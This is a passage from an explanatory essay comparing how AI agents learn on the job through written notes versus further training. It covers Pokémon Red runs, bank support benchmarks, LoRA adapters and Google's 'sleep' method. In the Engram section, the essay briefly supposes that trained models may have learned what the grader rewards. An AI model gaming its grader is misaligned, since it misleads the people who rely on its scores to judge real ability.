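These shares are probably too low because they are measured against a score of 1, which would mean answering every question without running a query. Even an agent that knows the database perfectly usually has to run one query to get the answer, so an experienced analyst would score about 0.93. Measured against that score, Opus 5.5's notes closed about two-thirds of the gap, and little was left to learn.

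The models have also improved a great deal even without notes. Opus 5.5 scores higher on its own than Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 did with all its experience. The comparison is rough because the software around the models differed, but an employer would have gained more by waiting for a better model than by letting the older one keep learning.

Anthropic also tested how much to tell a model about using its notes. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time. When Anthropic told it to read them first and to test its guesses, its score nearly doubled. Sonnet 5 read its notes about 90% of the time without a reminder. Specific rules could hurt the more capable models. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 both lost most of the benefit of their notes when Anthropic told them to record only failures. This may be because many useful facts about a database, such as which table holds the reviews,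 come from queries that worked.

### Nine files and 413 files

Anthropic also had its models play *Pokémon Red*, a 1996 video game in which the player explores a large map, trains creatures and earns badges for beating eight gym leaders. Each model had a folder it could write notes in. 机器之心 compares the folders of two models after about 10,000 steps.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, every object it picked up and every character it met. By the end, it had 413 files in 225 folders and had earned one badge. Because the state of the game kept changing, its detailed records were soon out of date, and it spent more and more time looking through them. At around step 10,000 it started building its fourth main folder. In the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine, and did nothing in the game.

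Claude Fable 5 had nine files of notes and had earned four badges. It recorded things it would otherwise have had to work out again, such as routes, plans for the gyms and how parts of the game worked. It did not record its money or location, since the screen showed both every turn. A top-level file held its current goals and rules it had written for itself on using its memory. Opus 5.5 took a similar approach and finished the game.

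Other differences between the models could easily explain the badges. More than a year separates the two, and Fable 5 would probably have beaten Sonnet 3.7 if neither had kept notes. To find out how much the notes mattered, Anthropic would have to give Sonnet 3.7 the nine files and see how far it got.

Some of Fable 5's rules also had little evidence behind them. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, it changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded on the eighth attempt. It then wrote a rule to change the timing after three or more failures. Catching depends partly on chance, so that attempt might have worked without the change. People form superstitions in the same way, and Kahneman and Klein would expect them to do so wherever feedback is noisy.

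### Lessons from a verdict or a correction

Tablan and colleagues tested agents that used a memory system called Spark on the 97 customer-support tasks at the bank Shi and colleagues invented. Tablan's team works at The Memory Company, which makes Spark, so they had an interest in a good result. The team has released its data and test software.

Each agent tried every task four times and could always search the bank's documents. In one version, the agent learned after each attempt only whether it had passed, and then wrote a lesson. After a failure, it could record what to avoid but could not claim to know the right answer. In another version, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Each lesson was a short rule for what to do in a particular situation. Tablan and colleagues also gave each model the other model's finished notes, which it could read but not change.

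| What the agent had | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's documents only | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Its own notes, from pass-or-fail verdicts | 10.3% | not tested |
| Its own notes, with corrections after failures | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| The other model's finished notes | 28.9% | 31.4% |

Averaged over all four attempts, Mistral Large, a model that firms can run on their own computers, succeeded 1.6 times as often with notes from verdicts as without notes, and 2.6 times as often with notes from corrections. Sonnet 5 succeeded 1.6 times as often with notes from corrections as without notes. On the fourth attempt alone, Mistral Large passed 23 tasks and Sonnet 5 passed 48.

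Repeating the same tasks favours an agent that just stores the answers. Tablan and colleagues give several replies to this objection. The simulated customer's words varied from one conversation to the next, so the agent had to recognise the situation before it could apply a rule. The agent also never saw the hidden description of the task. Finally, the notes helped a different model, which the researchers take as a sign that the notes contained general knowledge. This last reply is weak because both models faced the same 97 tasks, and stored answers would help any model given those tasks.

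Another of their results suggests that the notes taught the agents little about the bank in general. The agents tried all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so late in the first round an agent had lessons from dozens of other tasks at the same bank. Yet in that round Mistral Large passed 9 tasks with corrections and 6 without notes, and Sonnet 5 passed 26 with corrections and 22 without notes. These differences are small enough to be chance. A human clerk who had dealt with 80 customers would probably handle the 81st better. Tablan and colleagues think the agents didn't improve this way because most tasks in the benchmark each depend on their own rule. If they are right, the agents had little chance to show general improvement in this experiment.

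But many customers do have the same problems, and a support team that reliably solved them the second time would save a lot of work. The agents were not very reliable even on repeated tasks. Sonnet 5 still failed 49 of the 97 tasks on its fourth attempt, although it had received the correct actions after every earlier failure.

### Notes that make an agent worse

An agent with notes may trust something that is no longer true, while an agent without them has to look things up, which is slow but gives a current answer. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, describes an experiment in which the facts changed after the agents had recorded them. An agent that added to its notes but never removed anything scored 0.21, about a third lower than the 0.31 scored by an agent with no memory.

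XCON's rules went out of date in the same way, but DEC paid engineers to revise them. An agent that only adds notes keeps the old rule next to the new one and has to choose between them each time. Bronsdon also cites a survey of 435 papers on agents that run continuously, which found that researchers had worked more on storing and finding information than on correcting or deleting it.

A note can also be wrong from the start. In one *Pokémon Red* game, Claude had to cross a mountain from west to east, and it recorded that a building it used as a landmark was on the east side when it was on the west. When Claude next left the building, it concluded that it had crossed the mountain and noted that this part was done. It then fell three times down a one-way slope that took it back to an earlier road, and it had not reached the next city when the run ended.

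Anthropic then had Claude compare the folder containing the wrong note with the record of the game. Claude found the mistake and rewrote the note, and with the corrected folder it crossed the mountain and reached the city. Anthropic calls this review between sessions "dreaming". It requires keeping the original record, because Claude cannot tell from the notes alone that one of them was wrong when it was written. This was one game, so it shows that a review can repair a note but not how often it does.

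Agents also learn the wrong lesson from good records. In one furniture forecast, an agent decided it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed in New York the year before, so it forecast flat sales for the next five years. A year later it decided it had predicted too few, and forecast growth of about 16% a year. The forecasts before these two changes had scored 0.945 and 0.936, so the agent had little reason to make such large corrections. Asawa and colleagues use this case to illustrate how the latest result can outweigh everything an agent learned earlier.

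In the patient-survival task, one agent failed to use evidence it already had. By its 15th data set, it had seen several earlier studies with information on family history and test scores, which the current one lacked. It had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, 28 of which it could not observe in the current data. It decided that those 28 groups belonged to another study and gave them all the same estimate, which scored almost nothing. Xu and colleagues' worry about the unopened diary applies here, except that this agent had the earlier evidence available and judged it irrelevant.

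### Knowing what to write down

Most of the useful notes in these experiments contained context. Many recorded facts that a predecessor could have written down, such as the units in a price column, the channels in a radio band, the location of the tests in a repository and the route through a mountain. The bank rules and the Pokémon gym plans are procedures, but they apply to one bank and one game, and another model can read and follow them.

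The sales forecasts come closer to skill. Agents in that domain could keep their files, including programs and trained statistical models, from one year to the next. In a sample session, an agent adds the latest sales to its collection, fits a model of how demand grows, and uses it to make 75 forecasts. The saved program applies the growth rates, so the agent does not need to be able to explain them. Gains were by far the largest in this domain, but the saved programs may not be the reason, because the notepad and the full history both did well there too.

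In poker, experience hardly helped Sonnet 4.6, which is odd because a sentence or two would describe each opponent. Asawa and colleagues estimate that an expert who knew how each opponent played would win about 9.5 times the standard minimum bet per hand. Sonnet 4.6 won about 2.6 times that bet with no experience and 2.8 times with its full history. It may have failed to work out how its opponents played, or it may have known and been unable to take advantage. Giving it a written description of each opponent before the first hand would distinguish these explanations. If the description didn't help, it would be lacking skill at poker.

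Deciding what to record looks like a skill too, and the models seem to have learned it in training. None of them had worked with Anthropic's disguised database before, and all had the same opportunity to take notes, but the later models tested their guesses and the earlier ones did not. The later models were also better at most other things, so their note-taking may have improved only because they were more capable in general.

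Tablan and colleagues' results offer a better comparison, because the same model, Mistral Large, used notes from two different writers. It passed 28.9% of the tasks with Sonnet 5's notes, compared with 23.7% on its fourth attempt with its own. Both writers had received the correct actions for every task they failed, so they had much the same information to record. Sonnet 5 apparently wrote more useful notes, even for a weaker reader. The difference is only about five tasks, and each condition ran once, so it could be partly luck.

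Some of this skill can be put into words, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5 did for itself. An agent could in principle keep improving its rules for taking notes as it found out which notes it later used. That would take longer than any of these experiments lasted, since an agent can't tell whether a note was worth writing until it has had several chances to need it.

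## Experiments that compare notes with further training

If part of learning a job comes only with practice, an agent with good notes should improve further when its model is trained through practice. Several teams tested this in 2026. Their results need careful reading because training often uses data or computing that wasn't available for the notes, and some tests mainly required facts while others required judgment.

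### How a model practises a job

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a practice task several times and a grader scores each attempt. Suppose a support agent tries the same ticket eight times and fixes the fault in two of those attempts. The training program adjusts the weights to make the choices in those two more likely and the choices in the other six less likely, then moves on to another ticket. In supervised fine-tuning, which is simpler, the model learns to reproduce actions or answers that somebody has already judged good.

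Adjusting every weight is expensive, so most of these teams used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. A grid of weights W becomes

W + B × A

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. If B is 8 columns wide and A is 8 rows high, they contain 80,000 numbers between them, or 0.3% as many. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) treats both the original weights and adapters as places where a model can store memories. An agent whose adapter changes with experience is therefore no longer a frozen-weight agent, even though its original weights stay the same.

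The main risk of further training is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses some of its ability at old tasks as it learns new ones. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, list it among the basic obstacles to continual learning. The same problem led McClelland and colleagues to propose that the brain has two learning systems. Careful training may reduce this forgetting. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, reports that its Thomson models improved even at tasks it had not targeted, with almost no forgetting, though this is the company's description of its own product.

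### Practice at reading notes

Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) describes an experiment in which the notes stayed fixed and only the weights changed. According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, Engram sells models that it trains on each customer's information, so it had a commercial interest in finding that training helps.

The experiment used the files of an invented law firm (about 100 million tokens), the database of an invented office-supplies business, and Engram's own internal documents. A separate agent running Claude models wrote notes on each. Engram then trained smaller models, including Qwen 3.8 27B, to answer questions using the notes and the original material. The reward rose with accuracy and fell with cost, and none of the practice questions appeared in the test.

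In Engram's example, a new engineer asks which setup instructions to follow. The notes record that one document replaced another in September. They show which document is current but not which commands to type, so the agent also has to open the document. On another question, the notes might be enough, and opening the files would waste time. The facts are available in both cases, and the agent has to judge whether to look beyond the notes.

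Training raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points over the same model with the same notes. The trained models also beat leading models that had those notes. General ability evidently did not make up for the lack of practice on this material, although the trained models may have partly learned what the grader rewards.

The gain also lasted. A model trained on the first version of the notes still beat an untrained one after agents had made 23 million tokens of edits to the notes. The model probably learned how to use the notes, because the edits should have wiped out much of its advantage if it had mainly memorised their contents. But if the edits mostly added pages, the old facts would still be true, and a model that had memorised where a firm keeps its contracts would also have kept its lead. Testing the law firm's model at a second law firm would show how much of the gain was a general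 ability.

The two routes did not have equal resources. The trained model learned from graded practice, while nobody revised the notes in response to the untrained model's mistakes. The untrained model did benefit from some feedback, because an automatic method had tuned its prompt for the work. Engram puts the cost of training at 5 to 30% of the cost of building the notes. If a firm's notes cost $10,000, training would add $500 to $3,000, and a fair comparison would spend the same extra amount on the untrained model's notes.

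If the models learned a general ability to use notes, their makers could also train that ability once, before release. *Mem-α* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach agents to build their own memories from texts of up to 30,000 tokens, and the agents could then do the same with texts of more than 400,000 tokens. An agent trained this way could keep good notes in a new job even with frozen weights. Engram's result is therefore good evidence that practice adds something to notes, but weaker evidence that the practice has to happen on the job.

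### Practice at long runs of tasks

An agent that stays in a job also has to cope with the results of its own earlier work. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) describes a study of this problem, *No Reset*, by Romain Froger and colleagues. Most tests give an agent a clean start on every task. Froger and colleagues turned two such tests, one of general assistance and one of programming, into sequences in which the conversation, files and mistakes from one task carried over to the next. The agents became less reliable. Training on whole sequences instead of single tasks helped, even on kinds of work that the training had not included. Voss does not say how large these effects were.

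*CRONOS* (2026) tested robot-control models on four tasks in a row, after training them either with a reset after each task or without resets. The two kinds of training gave similar results on the first task. On the second, one model succeeded 40% of the time when trained without resets and 26% when trained with them. On the fourth, its success rate was nearly twice as high when trained without resets.

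Earlier work can help an agent as well as get in its way. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long data analyses and cleared the working environment partway through some of them. The reset helped agents that had been doing badly and hurt those that had been doing well. An agent therefore has to judge whether its earlier work is worth keeping, just as a new support engineer has to decide whether to continue a colleague's half-finished diagnosis or start again.

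Froger and colleagues compared two kinds of training, so their work can't show whether notes would have done as well. A written rule to recheck old files before using them might produce part of the same gain.

### The same lesson as text and as weights

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct comparison. When the agent failed a task, it reviewed its actions and wrote a reflection on its mistake. In one condition, it read the reflection before trying again. In another, the model turned the reflection into up to 24 short practice examples and trained an adapter on them, which took about a minute and a half on one high-end processor.

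The experiment used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test in which agents search the web, read files and run calculations. The agent, running Qwen 3.6 27B, solved 38.8% of them at the first attempt, 45.5% when it read its written reflections, and 55.8% with adapters. If we take the agent with adapters as the experienced worker, the reflections closed (45.5 − 38.8) ÷ (55.8 − 38.8), or 39%, of the gap.

But trying each task up to three times without a lesson solved 49.7%, a gain equal to 64% of the same gap. The agent with adapters could also make up to three attempts, including a last one with the adapter removed. Only about six of its 17 points therefore seem to come from the lesson, and the rest could come from the extra attempts. A single file of accumulated lessons also did worse than the adapters.

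Note-taking and further training both started from the same reflection, so they used nearly the same data but different amounts of computation. The computation used to expand a reflection into 24 training examples could have gone into writing a longer and better note. The lessons corrected how the agent worked, and none of the tasks belonged to a particular employer, so the experiment tested method and judgment more than context.

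Lessons from easy tasks also helped with harder ones. Kansal and colleagues trained 28 adapters on failures at GAIA's easiest level and tested them on 86 tasks from the next level. The success rate rose from 40.7% to 51.2%, while a second attempt without an adapter would have raised it only to 43%. The gain could not have come from stored answers, because the agent had never seen the harder tasks.

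The adapters had some of the same problems as notes. One adapter that held all the lessons did worse than a separate adapter for each, so the agent needed a library of adapters and a way to choose among them. It picked the adapter whose original task had the description most similar to the new task's. It did worse with the wrong adapter than with none. Xu and colleagues' worry about the unopened diary applies here too, because the agent still had to choose the right adapter even though the lessons were stored in weights. The lessons also didn't always hold. Of 185 tasks that the agent had once failed, it solved 18.9% on all three later encounters, compared with 9.7% when it simply retried.

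In *ParamMem*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) left the weights of the model that does the task unchanged and trained a second model on about 500 examples of the mistakes that particular problems tend to cause. When a new programming problem arrives, the second model writes a warning about likely mistakes, and the first model reads it together with its own earlier reflections. Xu and colleagues rely on this study and cite it as showing that reflections work better in weights than in an external store. That description is misleading, because the model that does the task still learns by reading.

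Agents with that writer's help did better than agents with only their own reflections, both at programming and at questions that require several documents. Yao and colleagues think the warnings helped because they were varied. Across five sets of tasks, the variety of an agent's reflections had a correlation of 0.76 with its success. On mathematics problems, however, worked solutions to similar problems, retrieved from a searchable file, mattered more than the trained warnings. The comparison was also unequal because the second model had learned from reflections that the other agents never saw. Without any training, ordinary written reflections had already raised one small model's score on a set of programming problems from 59% to 76%.

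### Taking the records away

A firm that has trained a model on its records might hope to stop searching them. *ENGRAM*, by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) at universities in Australia and China, tested when that is safe. Their method is unrelated to the company Engram.

Researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, a store of records from earlier tasks, including demonstrations by a stronger model. One version of the agent searched the records and kept its weights frozen. Another used an adapter trained on the same records but could not search them while working. The full system used the adapter, the records or both, depending on which had passed a test for that kind of task.

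| Task | Records only | Training only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival game | 26.9 | 30.8 | 34.2 |
| Household tasks in a text world | 82.1 | 85.1 | 90.3 |
| Online shopping | 75.0 | 78.6 | 83.4 |
| Questions that need several documents | 64.2 | 68.0 | 71.5 |
| Short factual questions | 50.6 | 51.5 | 53.7 |
| Calculations from financial reports | 64.0 | 66.9 | 69.3 |

Training alone beat records alone in every row, by less than four points each time, and the full system beat both. Both versions had the same records this time, but only the trained one used extra computing. Training's lead was smallest on the short factual questions, where a record that contains the answer leaves little need for judgment.

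For two of the tasks, Yang and colleagues also give the same model's score with neither records nor training. On the household tasks it scored 57.0, so records alone closed (82.1 − 57.0) ÷ (90.3 − 57.0), or 75%, of the gap to the full system. On the short factual questions it scored 37.8, and records alone closed 81% of the gap. These shares are approximate because the agents without records also worked from different prompts. They are high partly because each test repeats a limited range of tasks, so the records usually contain a useful precedent. In a job with more unusual cases, training would probably account for more of the improvement.

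Yang and colleagues then removed records from a trained model to see which ones it still needed. On questions that need several documents, the model scored 71.1 with all 600 records. When they removed nearly all of the records straight after training, the score fell to 66.8. When they instead removed the records for each kind of question only if the trained model did well enough without them, 269 records remained and the score was 70.9. Removing the same number at random gave 67.6.

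Training had therefore put only some of the records' value into the weights, and only testing could show which part. Deleting the records after training would risk losing the rest, much as a firm could lose useful knowledge by deleting its handbook once staff had finished their training course.

### New facts and new rules

Google's researchers have tried to make training work for new information as well. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026, introduces a phase, between periods of use, when a model absorbs what it has recently read. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares today's models to patients who cannot form new memories. Its remedy is based on the idea that the sleeping brain moves memories from a fast store to a slow one.

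The model sleeps in two stages. In the first, it switches on some unused weights and trains them to reproduce what its faster-changing parts have picked up. The older weights stay as they were, which protects what they store. In the second stage, which the researchers call dreaming, the model writes practice material about the new information and trains on it, with a reward for material that improves its performance. (The name has spread to other methods. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) discusses one by Lee and colleagues, who tested it only on artificial tasks built for the purpose.)

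Behrouz and colleagues tested the method on facts by having models learn passages of text and then answer questions about them without access to the text.

| How the model learned | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| It never saw the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary training on the passages | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| SEAL, an earlier method in which models write their own training material | 46.7% | 43.2% |
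| Sleep with dreaming | 48.9% | 46.2% |

The model learned almost nothing from ordinary training. It had to see the facts restated in many ways before it could use them, and even then it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. The questions test only context, since each answer is a phrase in the passage. A file works better than training here, because an agent that had saved the passage could usually have looked up the answer with almost no effort.

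Research on what happens inside models may explain why. Xu and colleagues cite one study that found ordinary fine-tuning changes how a model retrieves its stored knowledge but not the knowledge itself, and another that estimated 90% of the weight changes added no knowledge. These results would also fit Engram's finding that training mostly taught its models how to use their notes.

Other comparisons they cite also favor looking things up over training when a model needs facts, but are otherwise more even. Ovadia and colleagues (2024) found that searching documents was particularly effective for giving a model new facts, while training needed the right objective to work. In a 2026 study by a different Yang and colleagues, searching helped a great deal with questions about recent events, but supervised training had the highest accuracy overall. Mosbach and colleagues (2023) made the fairest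 comparison, using the same model and the same few examples for both methods. Models that trained on the examples and models that only read them did about equally well on unfamiliar material.

Translating a new language takes both facts and something closer to skill, because a translator has to know the vocabulary and combine it in sentences she has never seen. Behrouz and colleagues gave models material on Manchu and Kalamang, two languages missing from their training. With one language at a time, reading the material in the context window worked about as well as sleep or somewhat worse. When the models learned one language and then the other, those that only read the material in context lost most of what they had gained, while a model with three rounds of sleep kept nearly all of it. Models given ordinary training forgot at least one of the languages, and on at least one they did worse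 than the models that only read.

Sleep clearly did better than both rivals, but this shows an advantage over the context window, not over notes, because the test did not include an agent with external memory. Such an agent could keep a file on each language and open the one it needed, so it could learn Manchu without losing any Kalamang.

Sleep had its largest advantage on puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. A model that only read the examples solved none. One that also trained briefly on each puzzle's examples solved 10%, and one that had learned through sleep solved 80%. Xu and colleagues expect training to beat notes in cases like this, where the model has to work out the rule for itself.

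The test had only eight puzzles, and Behrouz and colleagues had first removed those that standard methods could not solve. The model also had only about a billion weights. It may have failed when it only read the examples because it was too weak to work out any rule that way, just as the small model in SkillsBench was too weak to benefit much from experts' files. A leading model might find the rule at once from the same examples and write it down, and its notes would then be enough.
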